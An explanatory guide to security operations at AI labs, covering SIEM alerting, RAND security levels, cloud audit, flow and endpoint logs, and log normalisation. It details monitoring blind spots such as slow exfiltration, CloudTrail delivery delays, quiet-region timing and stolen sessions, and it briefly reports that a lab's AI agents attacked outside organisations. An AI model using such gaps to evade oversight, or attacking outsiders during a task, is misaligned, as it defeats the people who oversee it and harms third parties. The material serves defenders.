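# Security operations at AI labs: collecting logs and detecting unusual behaviour by developers and API users

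## What a security operations centre at an AI lab protects and how it works

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Banks, hospitals and AI labs (the companies that train large AI models) all have such teams. The basic method is the same everywhere, but labs differ from other organisations in what they have to lose and how freely their staff and customers need to access it.

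A SOC works from telemetry, the records of activity that machines produce as they run, and rarely watches anyone directly. Most of its skill lies in picking out, from billions of routine records, the handful that a person should look at.

### From a record to a decision

In a hypothetical case, an engineer's account logs in at 02:10 from a laptop it has never used before. Eleven minutes later, the account starts copying files from a storage area that holds training code. The login service records the account, device and network address used to log in, and the cloud provider records each file request. Neither record is alarming alone, since people get new laptops and engineers copy code.

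Both records then go to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources, searches them and raises alerts. One search on the engineer's account returns the login and the copying together, which neither the login service nor the cloud provider could offer.

From there the SIEM can match or score. Matching needs a correlation rule, a written condition that joins several events, such as "a login from an unknown device, then more than 5 gigabytes of reads from a sensitive store within 30 minutes". Scoring needs a baseline, a description of the account's normal behaviour. Say that over the past sixty days the account read about 4 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day wobble) of 1 gigabyte. Tonight it read 9. A very plain anomaly score is the distance from normal in units of wobble:

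(9 − 4) / 1 = 5

That is an unusual night for this account, but the probability of an attack cannot be calculated from the 5 alone. The engineer may, for example, have changed teams on Monday.

If the rule matches or the score passes a threshold, the SIEM raises an alert and someone triages it, making an initial decision to dismiss, watch or investigate it. An analyst might check whether the company issued the laptop, then message the engineer. If these checks suggest a problem, the SOC ends the session, resets the credentials, cuts the laptop off from the network and preserves the logs.

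Suppose the answers show that the engineer was moving work to a replacement machine. The alert was then a false positive, an alert on harmless activity. If the SOC had 50 alerts that day and 2 were real, its precision (the share of alerts that are real) was 2/50, or 4%. At twenty minutes each, the other 48 took sixteen hours to investigate. Precision counts only the alerts that the SOC raised, so a team that almost never raises one can have excellent precision and still miss nearly every theft.

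### What there is to steal

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US non-profit research institute RAND, explains their value by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, and nobody can restrict or monitor how the thief uses it.

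*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's companion report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a training recipe or a way of cleaning data. Stealing them does not immediately give a thief a working model, and they are of little use without chips, data and engineers. But unlike stolen weights, they carry over from one generation of models to the next. Some are short enough to fit into a few lines of pseudocode or a brief conversation.

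The centre also protects customer data, meaning account records and whatever people type or upload. In late October 2026 a security startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached internal Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. In a Reuters story carried by NDTV, an Anthropic spokesperson said the data included some business contacts and a set of basic user account records.

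Attackers may also want to steal access to the API, the interface through which outside programs send queries to a model. A stolen API key lets someone use the model at a customer's expense and under that customer's name. Someone who pays for access can also use it to copy the model's abilities without stealing its weights. RAND lists distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, as one way to do this.

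### What RAND's two reports ask a lab to monitor

The 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, and the 2026 report lists 44 routes to the insights, six of them new. Several of the new ones, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or getting a researcher to reveal information in conversation, leave no log record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment across 46 companies in which friendly hackers captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, none of which a SIEM would have detected. But the experts they consulted rated exposed credentials and misconfigured systems as feasible routes even for the weakest attackers, and those routes do leave traces.

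Both reports sort attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and describe a security level for each class. The levels are cumulative, and each level for protecting insights builds on the corresponding measures for protecting weights. The table lists the parts on logging, detection and insiders.

| Level and attacker | For weights: RAND | For insights: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
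|---|---|---|
| 1: an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | An access log or audit trail; commercial network and endpoint security products | Detection software on key laptops and servers; intrusion detection that feeds alerts to a central team for triage |
| 2: a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Logs of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of weight copies across the network | A filter that blocks known malicious internet domains; a formal exit procedure for leavers; protection for whistleblowers |
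| 3: ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Automated anomaly detection; manual monitoring of sensitive interactions; an insider-threat programme; honeypots (decoys that no honest user has reason to touch) | Behavioural baselines for users, service accounts and critical systems; data-loss prevention; alerts on unusual flows between research compartments; staff screening and spot checks |
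| 4: a hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Hardware protection for the logs; comprehensive anomaly detection over them; an advanced insider-threat programme | Insider-risk surveillance; security logs on media that nobody can overwrite; "canary traps", or traceable altered copies of secrets |
| 5: a thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and state support | Complete network isolation for stored weights; supervised access for everyone | Government-style clearance; no remote work on insights |

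Most of what later sections describe belongs to level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) at this level. UEBA software learns baselines and alerts on departures from them, such as a spike in data access or a new path into a restricted area. Data-loss prevention, also at level 3, inspects outgoing transfers for protected material and blocks them where needed. A lab at level 2 would have the records needed to reconstruct a theft of weights, but might have no means of detecting one in progress. RAND acknowledges that its second level leaves insiders out of the threat model, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

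Level 4 mostly adds defences against attackers who interfere with the monitoring. An intruder with administrator rights can delete the records of the intrusion, which is why level 4 includes hardware protection and unerasable media. Monitoring of staff also becomes more intrusive, with insider-risk surveillance that correlates building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of communications.

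These lists are structured expert opinion, and neither project tested whether a given detection catches thieves. The first report drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the second on a workshop of 20 participants and follow-up conversations. Both reports describe their levels as a rough calibration tool, not a compliance standard. Experts agreed strongly on the first two levels, but for weights they differed over the details of level 3, where anomaly detection first appears.

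### Researchers who can open almost everything

A baseline is useful only if accounts normally do a narrower range of things than they could do. That may not be true at a lab, where researchers borrow each other's code, read about each other's experiments and move between projects. An account that opens a repository it has not used before may belong to someone doing their job.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a scenario in which Dr Chen, who chooses training data at a fictional lab, needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. At level 1, she logs in with proper authentication and reads the whole recipe. The lab logs her exchange with a colleague, but any employee may read the recipe, so her reading breaks no rule and doesn't look unusual. At level 3, the recipe is in a closed compartment. A cleared colleague writes her a summary without the technical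 details, and the transfer raises an alert because nothing has passed between those two compartments before. The lab can detect this only because it first separated the compartments. An employee who gathered material from one compartment after another would now also leave a pattern in the logs.

Drawing such boundaries slows research. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on the highest security level, argued that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US insider programmes would carry "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

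The fullest public account of this tension at an AI lab is Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (November 2026). It draws on five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. The central complaint, in the full text on NDTV, is that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, a "monorepo", where anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much research documentation was also on GitHub and Slack. The amount of material in the monorepo may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it. Three people also said that OpenAI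 had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools that researchers often modified.

OpenAI replied to Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all its code nor the model weights. It said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. One source agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, and another said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. On 3 November OpenAI announced a further "internal security sprint" in a post that appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Its partner in the sprint is Cathedral Systems, the startup that had just claimed responsibility for the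 Anthropic break-in.

The sources are anonymous and some of what they describe is in the past, so the story is weak evidence about OpenAI's controls today. Two other accounts lend it some support. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that executives had dismissed two employees' warnings months before the company's agents attacked outside organisations in July. The security firm Hacktron AI said, in the story on NDTV, that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and from there reached internal systems, including the monorepo. The Hacktron case matters most for a SOC because an intruder who takes over a staff account gains that employee's wide access, and the logs attribute the intruder's reading to the employee.

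### Terabytes that move for good reasons

Frontier model weights are terabytes in size, which helps defenders because, as RAND points out, a huge file is harder to copy unnoticed. But a rule that flagged every multi-terabyte transfer would also flag routine work, since training jobs save huge snapshots of the model as they run and engineers copy finished weights to the servers that answer customers.

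A patient thief can also take the weights in small amounts. Copying two terabytes at 20 gigabytes a day takes a hundred days, and 20 gigabytes may be an ordinary day's traffic for one researcher. RAND recommends narrowing what counts as legitimate use by keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and, at level 4, capping the output rate in hardware. The experts disagreed heatedly about that cap. Some thought it was incredibly useful and would hardly hinder legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work.

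For insights, size offers no such protection. A recipe that fits into an email will never show up as a spike in data volume.

### An API open to strangers

Commercial models have to answer queries online at all hours, so a lab can't isolate their weights nearly as thoroughly as it could if it had no customers. RAND counts this need for constant availability as a basic constraint.

The SOC also monitors API users, and it knows far less about them than about employees. An employee has a manager, a job title and months of history. One of the millions of people who use a big lab's models may have an email address, a payment card and an account that is ten minutes old, which is too new to have a baseline. The SOC also has no obviously forbidden act to look for, because someone distilling a model sends questions and collects answers, as every customer does. At level 3, RAND asks labs to monitor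 and block potentially malicious queries and to limit the number of queries per set of credentials. The limit helps against someone who sends many queries from one account, but much less against someone who spreads them across a thousand accounts.

### How little the labs disclose

Outsiders mostly can't tell which of these measures labs have. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were just finishing level 2 and moving solidly into level 3, with some much further behind, and added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". If the estimate was right, many labs were then only starting on automated anomaly detection and insider programmes. But it was one well-placed person's impression, and it is well over a year old.

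OpenAI's answers to Reuters fit the pattern. They cover repositories, reviews and investment, but not which systems send logs to the SOC, how many alerts it handles or what share of them are real. Some of this silence is reasonable, since a thief who knew an alert threshold could stay below it. But it also means outsiders cannot check whether a lab's monitoring works. Much of the evidence on detection therefore comes from other firms, and it applies to a lab only to the extent that their staff, data transfers and customers resemble the lab's.

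## What cloud audit logs, flow logs and endpoint telemetry record

RAND asks even a lab at security level 2 to log every sensitive interaction with its model weights. Whether a lab has those logs depends largely on its settings. Cloud providers log changes to a customer's systems by default and at no charge, but they leave most logging of data reads off, and stealing model weights mainly involves reading data.

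Labs don't disclose their settings, but the formats, defaults and prices that cloud providers and software vendors publish apply to labs as they do to any other customer.

### Audit logs in AWS

A cloud audit log is the provider's record of who called which function on which resource. In AWS, Amazon's cloud, the CloudTrail service writes this log. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists four types of event, and only the first is on by default. The prices come from AWS's current list.

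| Event type | What it records | Default | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Creating, changing or deleting resources, such as servers and storage areas | On | First copy free, then $2.00 per 100,000 events |
| Data | Operations inside a resource, such as reading one file | Off | $0.10 per 100,000 events |
| Network activity | Calls to AWS services from a customer's private network, through a private gateway | Off | $0.10 per 100,000 events |
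| Insights | Unusual rates of calls or errors | Off | Per 100,000 events analysed, for each type of Insight: $0.35 for management events, $0.03 for data events |

The split between management and data events matters most for detecting theft. S3, Amazon's file storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. The sample management events in AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* include one user listing an account's buckets and then granting someone full control of a bucket. An intruder preparing to steal files might do both, but if they then download every file in the bucket, the downloads don't appear in the management events. AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* therefore recommends turning on data events for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data.

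A data event for a file read has dozens of fields. These are the most useful ones in a sample that AWS publishes for S3 Tables, a variant of S3 for tabular data:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eventTime | 22 November 2024, 17:12:25 UTC | When the request finished |
| userIdentity | The user "myUserName" and an access key | Whose credentials made the request |
| sourceIPAddress | 192.0.2.0 | The network address it came from |
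| userAgent | aws-cli/2.18.5 | The program that made it |
| eventName | GetObject | The action, here reading a file |
| requestParameters | product-info.json | The file |
| bytesTransferredOut | 28,441 | Bytes sent to the requester |

Some of these fields are weak evidence. The requesting program supplies the userAgent text, so an attacker can put anything there. The identity field records whose credentials were used, so a request made with a stolen key appears under the victim's name. Finding a legitimate employee's requests also takes some care, because staff often sign in centrally and then take on a temporary role. The person's name is then part of a longer identifier, and a search of the username field misses it. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* gives a separate search for these sessions.

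The byte count also has gaps. According to the same AWS guide, data events do not capture bytes transferred, although the number may be available for some operations, including file reads. The guide says the count is zero for uploads, but the S3 Tables sample for an upload shows the full 28,441 bytes. A team that wants to alert on uploaded gigabytes should first upload a file of known size and check the byte count in the record.

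Logging data events for S3 doesn't cover every place where model weights might be. AWS's *Logging data events* lists separate resource types for ordinary buckets, high-speed "directory" buckets and snapshots of server disks, among many others. If a lab selects only ordinary buckets, someone can read a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from a disk snapshot without creating a data event.

Network activity events record calls made through the lab's VPC endpoints, which are private gateways between its virtual network and AWS services. An intruder on a training server might use keys to their own AWS account to upload the weights to their own bucket. Data events on the lab's buckets would not record that upload, but network activity events can if it goes through the lab's VPC endpoint. AWS's *Logging network activity events* lists detecting outside credentials as an example use. The lab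 has to turn the events on separately for each AWS service.

CloudTrail's Insights events come from a simple built-in anomaly detector. For management events, it learns from the past 28 days, according to AWS's *Costs for Insights events*. It analysed only management events until 20 November 2025, when AWS (2025) extended it to data events, so it can now flag a surge in file deletions, for example. It measures the rate of calls and errors, not their size, so a request for a 50-gigabyte file counts the same as a request for a 50-byte one.

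### What data events cost and how late they arrive

Price is one reason a lab might leave data events off, because training jobs can read enormous numbers of small files. At 10 billion reads a day, a made-up but plausible figure for a large lab, logging every read would cost $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, not counting storage. Logging every read of a bucket of finished weights, at 200,000 reads a day, would cost 20 cents a day.

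As a compromise, a lab can use CloudTrail's filters to log only the sensitive buckets. This works as long as the sensitive files stay in those buckets. If someone copies a checkpoint into an unlogged scratch bucket, perhaps for a good reason, CloudTrail records the initial copying but not later reads of the copy.

AWS (2025) also offers five-minute summaries of data events, showing access frequency, error rates and the most common actions. These spare analysts from processing every record, but AWS charges $0.03 per 100,000 events for them, on top of the CloudTrail charge for the data events.

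CloudTrail takes about five minutes on average to deliver records, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, which states that this time is not guaranteed. *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) measured a week of events in the accounts of Cox's company, Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within slightly more than five. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found nothing about the late events that explained the delays.

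Cox's data fit a simple model in which the first event in a region starts a five-minute timer, later events join it in a buffer, and CloudTrail writes out the whole buffer when the timer ends. An event in a busy region usually arrives partway through a cycle and waits less than five minutes, but one in a quiet region waits the full five. He remarks that an attacker who wanted to delay detection would pick a region the victim rarely uses. The data come from one small company's AWS accounts, and a lab's traffic may behave differently.

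A gigabit connection can move about 37 gigabytes in the five minutes it takes a CloudTrail record to reach the SOC. A server with a 100-gigabit connection could in principle send 3,750 gigabytes in that time, which is in the range of a complete set of frontier weights. CloudTrail can only document a theft that fast, so preventing it requires limits on outgoing traffic.

Records also arrive out of order. CloudTrail marks late ones with an "addendum" field that gives the reason. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the possible reasons as a delivery delay, a correction or an outage. Software that checks each half-hour of logs only once will miss a record that arrives the next morning.

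An empty search can also mislead an investigator. Every AWS account has a free Event history, which AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes as an unalterable record of the past 90 days of management events in a region. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* notes that this history never includes data events, such as object downloads, even if the customer pays to log them elsewhere. Searching it for downloads will therefore return nothing, even if someone has stolen data.

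### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure make much the same distinction. Google always writes its Admin Activity logs, which cover changes to resources, and doesn't charge for them. Its Data Access logs, which include file reads, are off by default for almost every service, and customers pay by the gigabyte to keep them. The record of a file read includes the caller's email address and network address, the method called and the file name. It also includes the program's name, which the caller supplies, in a field called "callerSuppliedUserAgent".

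In Azure, the Activity Log keeps 90 days of changes by default. To record file reads, a customer has to create a "diagnostic setting" for each storage account and pay for wherever the records go. Each record includes the operation, the caller's address, the size of the response and the method of authentication. The authentication method matters because Azure also accepts a shared account key in place of a personal login. If a thief uses the shared key, the log shows an address and a file name but doesn't identify a person. Both providers normally deliver records within minutes.

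### Flow logs

A flow log summarises network connections without their content. Its unit is the connection tuple, the five values that identify one conversation between two machines: source address, source port, destination address, destination port and protocol. AWS's default format is a single line of 14 fields. With invented values, it looks like this:

`2 123456789012 eni-0a1b2c3d 10.0.4.17 203.0.113.50 49152 443 6 9200000 13800000000 1793000000 1793000600 ACCEPT OK`

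This record shows that an internal server sent 13.8 gigabytes to an outside address in ten minutes. The first fields give the format version, the account, the network card, the two addresses and the two ports. Port 443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic, and protocol 6 is TCP, which carries most web traffic. The next fields give the number of packets (9.2 million), the number of bytes (13.8 billion), and the start and end times in seconds. The remaining fields show that the firewall accepted the traffic and that the logging worked normally.

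By default, AWS adds up packets over a ten-minute aggregation interval before it writes a line, so the line above could describe a steady stream or a ten-second burst followed by no traffic. Customers can shorten the interval to one minute, which shows more precisely when traffic occurred but produces more lines to store. AWS then takes several more minutes to deliver the logs. None of the three big clouds writes flow logs until a customer enables them.

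Google Cloud also samples. It examines only a fraction of packets and then, by default, keeps half of the resulting records. If each packet has an independent chance p of being in the sample, the chance of missing a connection of n packets altogether is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, sampling misses a connection of 10 packets entirely 35% of the time, but essentially never misses one of 9.2 million packets. Discarding half the records also hides small transfers more than large ones. A long transfer still leaves many records, and because Google scales up the byte counts to account for skipped traffic, their sum should be close to the true total. A training recipe sent in one short message may produce only one record, which has a 50% chance of being discarded, so sampled flow logs are poor evidence about stolen ideas, although they are good evidence about stolen weights.

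Byte counts are useful even without the content, which would usually be encrypted anyway. Encryption doesn't hide where a server sent data, when, or how much. The cloud's network writes the flow log outside the server, so an intruder who controls the server can't edit the entries about it.

A flow log may not show whether an upload went to the lab's own bucket or a thief's, because many customers share the addresses of Amazon's storage service. A network activity event can distinguish the two uploads because it records the credentials used. AWS flow logs also omit traffic to the local service that gives a server its temporary credentials, so stealing credentials from that service leaves no flow record.

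### Endpoint telemetry

Endpoint telemetry comes from software on the laptop itself and records its processes, files and connections, whereas audit and flow logs describe the laptop from the outside. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, is a convenient example because its format is public. Whenever a program starts, Sysmon records the time, the user, the program's path and full command line, a digital fingerprint of the program file, and the path and command line of the program that started it (its parent).

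Linking each process to the parent that started it gives a process tree. In an ordinary case, a researcher opens a terminal, which starts a command shell, which starts Amazon's copying tool. If a PDF reader starts the same tool, someone has probably opened a malicious document. The copying command may be identical in both cases, and only the tree distinguishes them. Because operating systems reuse process numbers, Sysmon also gives each process a unique identifier so that two processes with the same number aren't confused.

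The command line can be very informative or almost useless. A direct copy command names the source and destination, but "python run.py" could start a training experiment or a theft, and an analyst would have to read the script to find out which.

Endpoint telemetry covers file activity less completely. Sysmon records when a file is created, with its path and the program that created it, but not its size. It doesn't record ordinary file reads, because computers read files constantly. Copying a checkpoint to an external drive therefore produces a file creation event, while uploading it through a browser may leave only a record of a network connection. Commercial endpoint products often record more, including when someone plugs in a drive.

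Endpoint telemetry coverage is usually best on company laptops, but a lab's most valuable files are mostly on servers. Engineers may resist security software on training machines because it uses processor time and can cause failures. Training clusters also often use network cards that move data directly from one machine's memory to another's, bypassing the operating system that endpoint software monitors.

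Many labs run jobs in containers, which are isolated packages of software. Dozens can share one server, and some exist for only seconds, with their local files deleted when they end. A sensor on the server can detect their processes, but it has to record which container and job each process belonged to at the time, because nobody can look that up afterwards.

### Other records a lab needs

The identity provider, the central login service, records each sign-in with its device, IP address and result. These records can show the SOC that an account signed in from a new laptop, but they show little about what the account did next.

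Source-control systems record who copied which code repository. GitHub's business service keeps these records for only seven days, compared with 180 days for most other events. Each record covers the whole repository, and GitHub can't log which files someone reads once the copy is on a laptop. If a company has one huge repository, as Reuters' sources said of OpenAI, investigators can learn very little from the record about which secrets an employee was after.

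Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across a cluster, has its own audit log. The administrator chooses how much detail it records, and without an audit policy it records nothing. It can record that an engineer opened a command line inside a running container, but not what the engineer typed there. A model registry, the catalogue of trained models and their locations, can record who looked up or downloaded a model through it, but not downloads by someone who already knows the storage path and goes directly to the bucket.

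Labs' staff also use AI tools that can read files and run commands, and these tools need their own logs. The SIEM vendor Elastic describes the two kinds available for Anthropic's Claude in a post that promotes its own product. The Compliance API, an administrative log, covers more than 300 event types, including sign-ins, new API keys, data exports and connections to outside tools. It doesn't record which tools an agent called, which files it touched, which commands it ran or which approvals it received. Customers have to set up separate telemetry for those. With only the administrative log, a SOC could see that someone connected an agent to a storage system, but not what the agent then read.

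### One checkpoint, copied to a laptop

Suppose a researcher copies an 800-gigabyte checkpoint, stored as 400 files of 2 gigabytes each, from an S3 bucket to her laptop one evening. Amazon's command-line tool downloads large files in pieces of about 8 megabytes by default, so it makes roughly 100,000 requests. On a gigabit connection, the copy takes about an hour and 47 minutes.

| Source | What it would contain | What it would miss |
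|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Her sign-in, device and address | Everything she did after signing in |
| CloudTrail management events | The role she took on, and any listing of buckets | Every file read |
| CloudTrail data events | About 100,000 reads, with her session, address, file names and usually bytes | Where the files went after the download |
| CloudTrail network activity events | Nothing, unless the requests went through the lab's VPC endpoint | A direct download over the internet |
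| Flow logs | Nothing, unless a company VPN carried the download through the lab's cloud network | File names and, often, the person |
| Endpoint telemetry on a company laptop | The process tree, the copy command and 400 new files | File sizes, in Sysmon's case, and everything if she used a personal laptop |
| Kubernetes audit log | Nothing | The whole copy, which never touched the cluster |
| Source control | Nothing | The whole copy, since no code moved |
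| Model registry | Perhaps a lookup of the checkpoint's location | A direct read from the bucket |
| AI tool telemetry | The commands, if she asked an agent to make the copy | A copy she made herself |

The flow log does not record this download, because the files travel straight from Amazon's storage service to the laptop and a flow log covers only the lab's own virtual network. A lab that relied on flow logs to catch large downloads would have missed this one.

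With data events on, the SOC can see that 800 gigabytes went to one person, but only by adding up 100,000 records, because no single record shows more than about 8 megabytes. At AWS's list price, these records cost ten cents.

If data events were off that evening, the SOC has no record of the file names, the volume or the link between the researcher and the checkpoint, and turning data events on the next morning will not recover that information. If she used a company laptop, its endpoint records may still show the copy. If a thief used her stolen session on another machine, the lab has records of a sign-in and a role change, which may look much like the start of her normal working day. The AWS bill would rise by around $70 at standard rates for outgoing data, but it would not show who copied the data. S3 server access logs would help if the lab had already turned them on, although AWS recommends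 data events for identifying the person.

Even with all of these logs enabled, the copy would be harder to trace if the researcher first loaded the checkpoint onto a training server. CloudTrail would record a read by the server's service account, just as it does for every training job. When she then copied the checkpoint from the server to her laptop, the flow log would show a large transfer but not who made it. Only the server's endpoint telemetry, if there is any, would connect both steps to her.

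### Storm-0558 and the log that cost extra

In May 2023 a hacking group based in China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. It had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge login tokens, which prove that a user has signed in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw, Microsoft's systems also accepted the forged tokens for business and government mailboxes. Those affected included the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people as victims.

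The State Department's SOC found the intrusion in mid-June through an alert it had written on MailItemsAccessed, a log that records when a program opens messages in a mailbox, much as a data event records the reading of a file. At the time, Microsoft included that log only in its more expensive licences. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said they knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the activity. Victims on cheaper licences did not have this log to search and depended on someone else to notice the intrusion, which took about a month.

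The department needed a rule and an analyst who took the alert seriously, but no rule could have worked without the log record. After criticism from officials and customers, Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to include MailItemsAccessed and other detailed logs in its standard licences, and it extended the default retention for those customers from 90 to 180 days. The change reached US federal agencies in February 2024. It applied to Microsoft's email and office services. In the big clouds, customers mostly still have to turn on and pay for file-read records.

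Microsoft said that it also had no logs showing the theft of the signing key, because of its retention policies. It never established how the group got the key.

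## How a SIEM collects, standardises and stores logs

A researcher who copies a checkpoint to her laptop can leave records with the identity provider, the cloud provider and the laptop's endpoint software. Each uses its own format and may use a different name for her. To search the records together, a SIEM has to collect them, convert them to one format and link the different names to the same person.

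The evidence here again comes mostly from cloud providers, software vendors and government agencies, not from AI labs.

### Moving logs out of an intruder's reach

The hackers in Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign against US infrastructure, tried to alter or delete logs of their activity, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). The centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and wrote the guidance with CISA and other partners.

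The usual defence is to export logs as soon as they are created. In AWS, an "account" is a container for resources with its own administrators, and a company can send CloudTrail records from all its accounts to a bucket in a separate logging account. Yi (2024) explains in an undergraduate thesis, *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy*, that the main benefit of separate accounts is that access stops at the account's boundary unless someone deliberately extends it. An intruder who takes over a research account may be able to stop new records, but can't delete the ones already exported.

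The logging account can also protect the files with S3's Object Lock, which can stop anyone, including administrators, from deleting or overwriting them until a set date. CloudTrail can also write an hourly digest, a signed list of fingerprints of that hour's log files, which includes the fingerprint of the previous digest. Digests don't prevent tampering, and they reveal it only if somebody checks them. A check can detect an altered log file because its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the digest, and a missing digest because the next one still contains its fingerprint.

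The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests putting the log store and the SIEM in a closed part of the network that lets only log traffic in. This can hamper SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which needs to reach the rest of the network to take automatic countermeasures such as disconnecting a laptop.

The centre also recommends sending logs to the store first and having the SIEM read them from there. If logs go to the SIEM first, the store receives only what the SIEM has already processed. A faulty setting could then garble a field and leave investigators with no original to consult.

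### Parsing and mapping to a common schema

Parsing splits a record into fields. Mapping then gives equivalent fields the same name, since one product may call a network address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress". Without mapping, a rule about network addresses would need a separate version for each product.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which Amazon, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, is a public set of such names. It assigns every record to a class and defines the fields of each class. Here is an invented CloudTrail record of one file read during the checkpoint copy, before and after mapping:

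| Meaning | CloudTrail, before | OCSF, after |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | eventName: GetObject | class_uid: 6003 (API Activity); activity_id: 2 (Read); api.operation: GetObject |
| Time | eventTime: 2026-10-26T18:05:00Z | time: 1793037900000 |
| User | userIdentity.arn: …/ResearchRead/botocore-session-1793036112 | actor.user.name: botocore-session-1793036112 |
| Credential | userIdentity.accessKeyId: ASIA…7QX | actor.user.credential_uid: ASIA…7QX |
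| Network address | sourceIPAddress: 198.51.100.23 | src_endpoint.ip: 198.51.100.23 |
| File | requestParameters.key: run-12/part-0001 | resources.name: run-12/part-0001 |
| Bytes sent | additionalEventData.bytesTransferredOut: 8388608 | unmapped.bytesTransferredOut: 8388608 |

Two seconds earlier, Sysmon on her laptop recorded the start of the copying program:

| Meaning | Sysmon, before | OCSF, after |
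|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | EventID: 1 | class_uid: 1007 (Process Activity); activity_id: 1 (Launch) |
| Time | UtcTime: 2026-10-26 18:04:58.212 | time: 1793037898212 |
| User | User: `LAB\mlopez` | actor.user.name: mlopez |
| Device | Computer: LT-0417 | device.hostname: LT-0417 |
| Program | Image: `C:\…\aws.exe` | process.file.path: `C:\…\aws.exe` |
| Command | CommandLine: `aws s3 cp s3://checkpoints/run-12 …` | process.cmd_line: `aws s3 cp s3://checkpoints/run-12 …` |
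| Parent program | ParentImage: `C:\…\powershell.exe` | process.parent_process.file.path: `C:\…\powershell.exe` |

Both times are now in milliseconds since the start of 1970, so software can sort the records together. The user names are now in the same field, but they still don't match. Amazon's copying tool generated the name "botocore-session-1793036112" from the current time because the researcher hadn't supplied one.

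OCSF's API Activity class has no dedicated field for bytes read from storage, so this mapping leaves the byte count in "unmapped", which holds values that have no field of their own. Another engineer might put it in the field for the length of a web response. A rule that adds up downloads has to read whichever field the engineer chose.

Log formats also change. AWS advises customers to check that each CloudTrail record has the major version their parser was written for and an equal or higher minor version. On 14 July 2025, AWS changed how CloudTrail identifies users of IAM Identity Center, its central sign-in service, and told customers to update their workflows beforehand. A parser that nobody updated might leave the user field empty without reporting an error, and any rule that used the field would stop matching.

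The Australian guidance warns that teams can mistake a failed search for evidence that nothing happened. It recommends that they detect when a system stops sending logs. Teams could also count the records that arrive with an empty user field.

After mapping, the SIEM enriches each record by adding facts that the source didn't have. For the file read, it might add that the bucket holds model weights and that the network address belongs to a home broadband provider. For the laptop record, it might add the owner's name and team. These facts are best added when the record arrives, because people change teams and providers reassign addresses, so a lookup six months later could return the wrong answer.

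The SIEM then adds the record to an index, which lists where each value occurs, so that the SIEM can search for one account without reading every record.

### Tracing a role back to a person

Identity resolution means working out which person or job performed the activity in a record. It matters more than any other step here, because an account's baseline is only as accurate as the assignment of records to that account.

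When someone takes on a role, AWS issues a temporary access key, and according to AWS, the log entries for the role's later calls normally contain "Role identity only (no user)". To find the person behind the file read, the SIEM has to work backwards:

1. It takes the access key ID, ASIA…7QX, from the file-read record.
2. It finds the AssumeRole record, which CloudTrail wrote when AWS issued that key. This record contains the new key's ID but not its secret part.
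3. It checks who asked for the key. If that was another role, it repeats the search, since users can go from one role to the next ("role chaining").
4. It looks up the result in a table that links each employee's cloud identity, laptop login and email address.

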